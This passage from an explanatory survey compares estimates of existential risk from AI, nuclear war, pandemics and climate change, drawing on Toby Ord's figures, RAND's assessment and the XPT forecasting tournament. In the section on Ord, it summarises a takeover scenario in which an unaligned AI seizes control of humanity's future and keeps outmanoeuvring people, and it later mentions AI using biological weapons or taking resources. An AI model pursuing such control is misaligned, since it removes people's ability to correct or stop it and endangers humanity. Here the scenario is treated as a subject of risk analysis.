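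The Foundation's label for the chapter, "Risk 4", is a chapter number rather than a rank, and AI did not climb from tenth to fourth between 2015 and 2025. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) mentions that the five risks differ in probability but does not rank them. Each chapter has its own authors, who make the case for their own subject and can show how a disaster might unfold and which treaties are missing. On both points, Garcia gives a policymaker far more information than a severity score of 5.28 does. But nobody who wrote about AI had to compare it with asteroids on the same scale, and both the authors and the meaning of "AI" change from one edition to the next.

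### RAND's assessment for the US government

Expert judgements are easier to compare when a single team assesses every threat, as the American research organisation RAND did in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). Congress had required the study, which RAND wrote for the Department of Homeland Security. It covered AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, chiefly because of the first four threats, which are driven by human activity. It treated AI both as a direct threat that could leave people without control over their own future and as a factor that could worsen nuclear, biological and climate dangers. RAND was much less sure about AI than about asteroids, whose frequency scientists can estimate from craters and telescope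 surveys.

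## Probability estimates by existential-risk scholars and forecasters

Probabilities let readers compare AI, nuclear war and other dangers on one scale, unlike separately written chapters in an expert report. Researchers produce them in three main ways. One author can study every danger and make a personal judgement about each. A poll can collect estimates from many specialists, and its results are usually reported as a median. In a structured forecast, participants also explain their estimates, debate them and revise them.

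For AI, all three methods depend on opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion without direct reference to a model or data.

### Toby Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each major danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. An existential catastrophe need not mean extinction.

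| Danger | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord put the risk from it at about 1 in 5 if people develop, this century, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches human abilities in all areas. His overall figure of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI therefore implies about an even chance of AGI this century. In his main scenario, the builders fail to give the system the right goals and it takes control of the future from humanity. People could not recover because the system would keep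 outmanoeuvring them. Ord ranked nuclear war far lower because he knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with today's arsenals would kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation.

Ord wrote that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts AI between about 3% and 30% and engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. These ranges overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Nuclear war, at 0.03% to 0.3%, is well below both. The blogger MichaelA, who reviewed the book in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), thought a factor of 3 was surprisingly precise for such a subject and couldn't tell what "unaligned AI" included. Ord mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI as further threats. If his 1 in 10 estimate excludes them, his total for AI should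 be higher.

Ord revisited the estimates in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers because none of the risks had moved far, but he described whether they had risen or fallen. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which makes extreme heating less likely. He said nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction.

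Ord did not see the risk from AI as clearly rising or falling. He thought it was bad that the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, but good that governments had begun to pay attention. The leading systems had also changed from game-playing agents to language models, which absorb a great deal about human values from text and don't inherently pursue goals. He expected that people could turn language models into agents, and companies have since done so, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring than it was in 2024.

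### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to try to improve on individual judgement by having people with different views argue. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their arguments and revised their forecasts.

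The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as any fall in the population to below 5,000. Both definitions depend on the number of people, so participants didn't have to decide what humanity's "potential" was.

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy, so for the long-range questions the Institute rewarded people who accurately predicted what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The table gives the median forecasts from the final stage. Rose Hadshar and the Institute reported the AI figures, and the Institute reported the nuclear weapons figures.

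| Group | Outcome | Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Domain experts | Catastrophe | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
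| Domain experts | Catastrophe | Nuclear weapons | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Domain experts | Extinction | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Domain experts | Extinction | Nuclear weapons | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The domain experts put AI first for both outcomes by 2100. However, the AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear specialists, so the ranking compares each group's estimates for its own subject. The ranking would be misleading if AI specialists are more inclined to worry about AI than nuclear specialists are to worry about nuclear weapons.

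The ranking also depends on the time horizon. For the period up to 2030, superforecasters considered nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and 10 times as likely to cause extinction. Experts also considered nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but rated the two threats equally likely to cause extinction. In the forecasts up to 2050, AI ranked above nuclear weapons on every measure except the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe.

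The main reason for the switch is that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Participants pointed out that most of the bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere and some people live on remote islands or Arctic tundra. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, because nobody has been able to test the models of it. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure suggests that about 1 nuclear catastrophe in 50 would end in extinction, compared with about 1 AI catastrophe in 6. For the experts, the figures are about 1 in 15 and 1 in 4. These ratios are rough, because a ratio of two medians need not match what any participant believed. Sceptics about AI replied that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others thought it might use biological weapons or take resources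 that people need to survive.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, below their figure for nuclear weapons. Ord, by contrast, considered engineered pandemics more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential. Hadshar's comparison has no figure for climate change. The tournament included questions about global temperature and clean technology, but those forecasts can't be used to rank climate change by deaths.

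Both groups also gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. When the superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, their final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. One explanation is that they thought AI was underfunded relative to its risk.

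### Why the groups did not converge

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of argument barely changed the gap. Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of it. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters'.

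Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

Selection may have widened the gap. The organisers advertised in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers were already unusually interested in existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Another commenter noted that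 about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed for all four months may not be typical of their professions.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' answers, seems to favour the lower estimates. Participants who scored best gave lower risks, and the top fifth of AI experts put extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. However, that top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time talking to each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

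### What the short-range results show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. Individual forecasters in both groups beat the educated public, but did not beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

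Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

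Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk, for AI or anything else, so the results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. The results do give a reason to revise any low estimate that assumed slow AI progress. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the medians are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

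### Newer estimates

Much of the newer forecasting covers one danger at a time. In November 2025, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects repeated forecasts of AI progress. A panel on AI alone can show whether specialists are becoming more worried, but not whether they should worry more about AI than about nuclear war.

The same limit applies to surveys of AI researchers. In a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Neither figure is directly comparable to the tournament's 3%, because the survey set no deadline and asked about a broader outcome than extinction.

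The Institute's 2024 study with the Open Nuclear Network covered only nuclear weapons and defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths. The Open Nuclear Network's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace* (2024) reports a median estimate of a 5% chance by 2045 among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance by 2050 to a nuclear disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, about 80 times the 2024 study's threshold. The more destructive event can't be more likely over the same period, and five extra years don't explain the difference. The two studies had different participants and dates, but the gap suggests that estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how and when somebody asks for them.

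Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of extinction risks considers AI alongside other threats. According to *What could go wrong?*, he concludes that humanity would be hard to wipe out because most disasters would leave a refuge somewhere. Australia, for example, might stay fairly habitable after a supervolcano cooled the planet. He worries more about failures that spread through power and food supplies and leave survivors exposed to the next disaster. He sees the greatest danger in human activity, including nuclear weapons and possible future AGI.

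### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The estimates vary widely, which is a reason to doubt them. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, reports that when one survey asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years, their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of the question also affects the answers. When the Institute asked the public for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities.

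Beard and colleagues scored each method for rigour and for how well it handles uncertainty. They rated individual judgement low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Surveys scored slightly higher, and structured exercises in which experts exchange reasons scored higher still. Beard and colleagues recommended these exercises for AI in particular. The tournament held two years later was an improvement because participants had to write down their arguments, but it did not produce agreement. Mathematical models don't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

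Ranking uncertain estimates also creates a problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one is ten times too high is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The top-ranked threat is then almost certainly overestimated, even though no individual estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Threats with the vaguest evidence have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to rank first. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) applies this argument to rankings like Ord's. The factor of 50,000 comes from a simple model with assumed error sizes, and titotal says the post is not rigorous science. The direction of the bias is still a good reason to discount AI's lead over asteroids, though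 it doesn't show that AI should rank lower than first.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the values behind the estimates. *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field's main definitions assume a contested vision of the future in which humanity ought to become vastly more numerous and technologically powerful. Under that vision, a comfortable world that stopped developing forever could count as an existential catastrophe. Many people would disagree, and they had no part in choosing the definitions. Cremer and Kemp also think the field is too small and uniform to speak for humanity. The tournament mostly avoids the first objection by defining outcomes by head counts, but its recruitment lends some support to the second.

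Climate change may rank low partly because researchers have neglected the worst cases. Kemp and colleagues make this argument in *Climate Endgame* (2022) and call for more research on warming of 3°C and above, and on how it could combine with famine, war and disease to cause a collapse. Ord divides climate risk into carbon emissions, the warming they cause and the damage from that warming. The good news in his 2024 talk concerned only emissions and warming, so it doesn't settle the question about damage that Kemp and colleagues raise. The lack of research makes Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 less reliable, though it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

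Some critics think governments should not use these estimates at all. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority, so a poorly supported estimate could redirect a lot of public money.

Defenders of explicit estimates can reply, as the Global Challenges Foundation did in 2015, that planners without a number tend to assume zero. An explicit estimate also lets other people find mistakes in it. Anyone who thinks Ord's 1 in 10 is too high can dispute the even chance of AGI, the 1 in 5 chance of disaster if it arrives, or both. This is a good argument for publishing rough numbers with the reasoning behind them, but a much weaker one for repeating them without it. Beard and colleagues found that researchers often leave out their reasoning and uncertainty, partly because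 they fear looking less credible.
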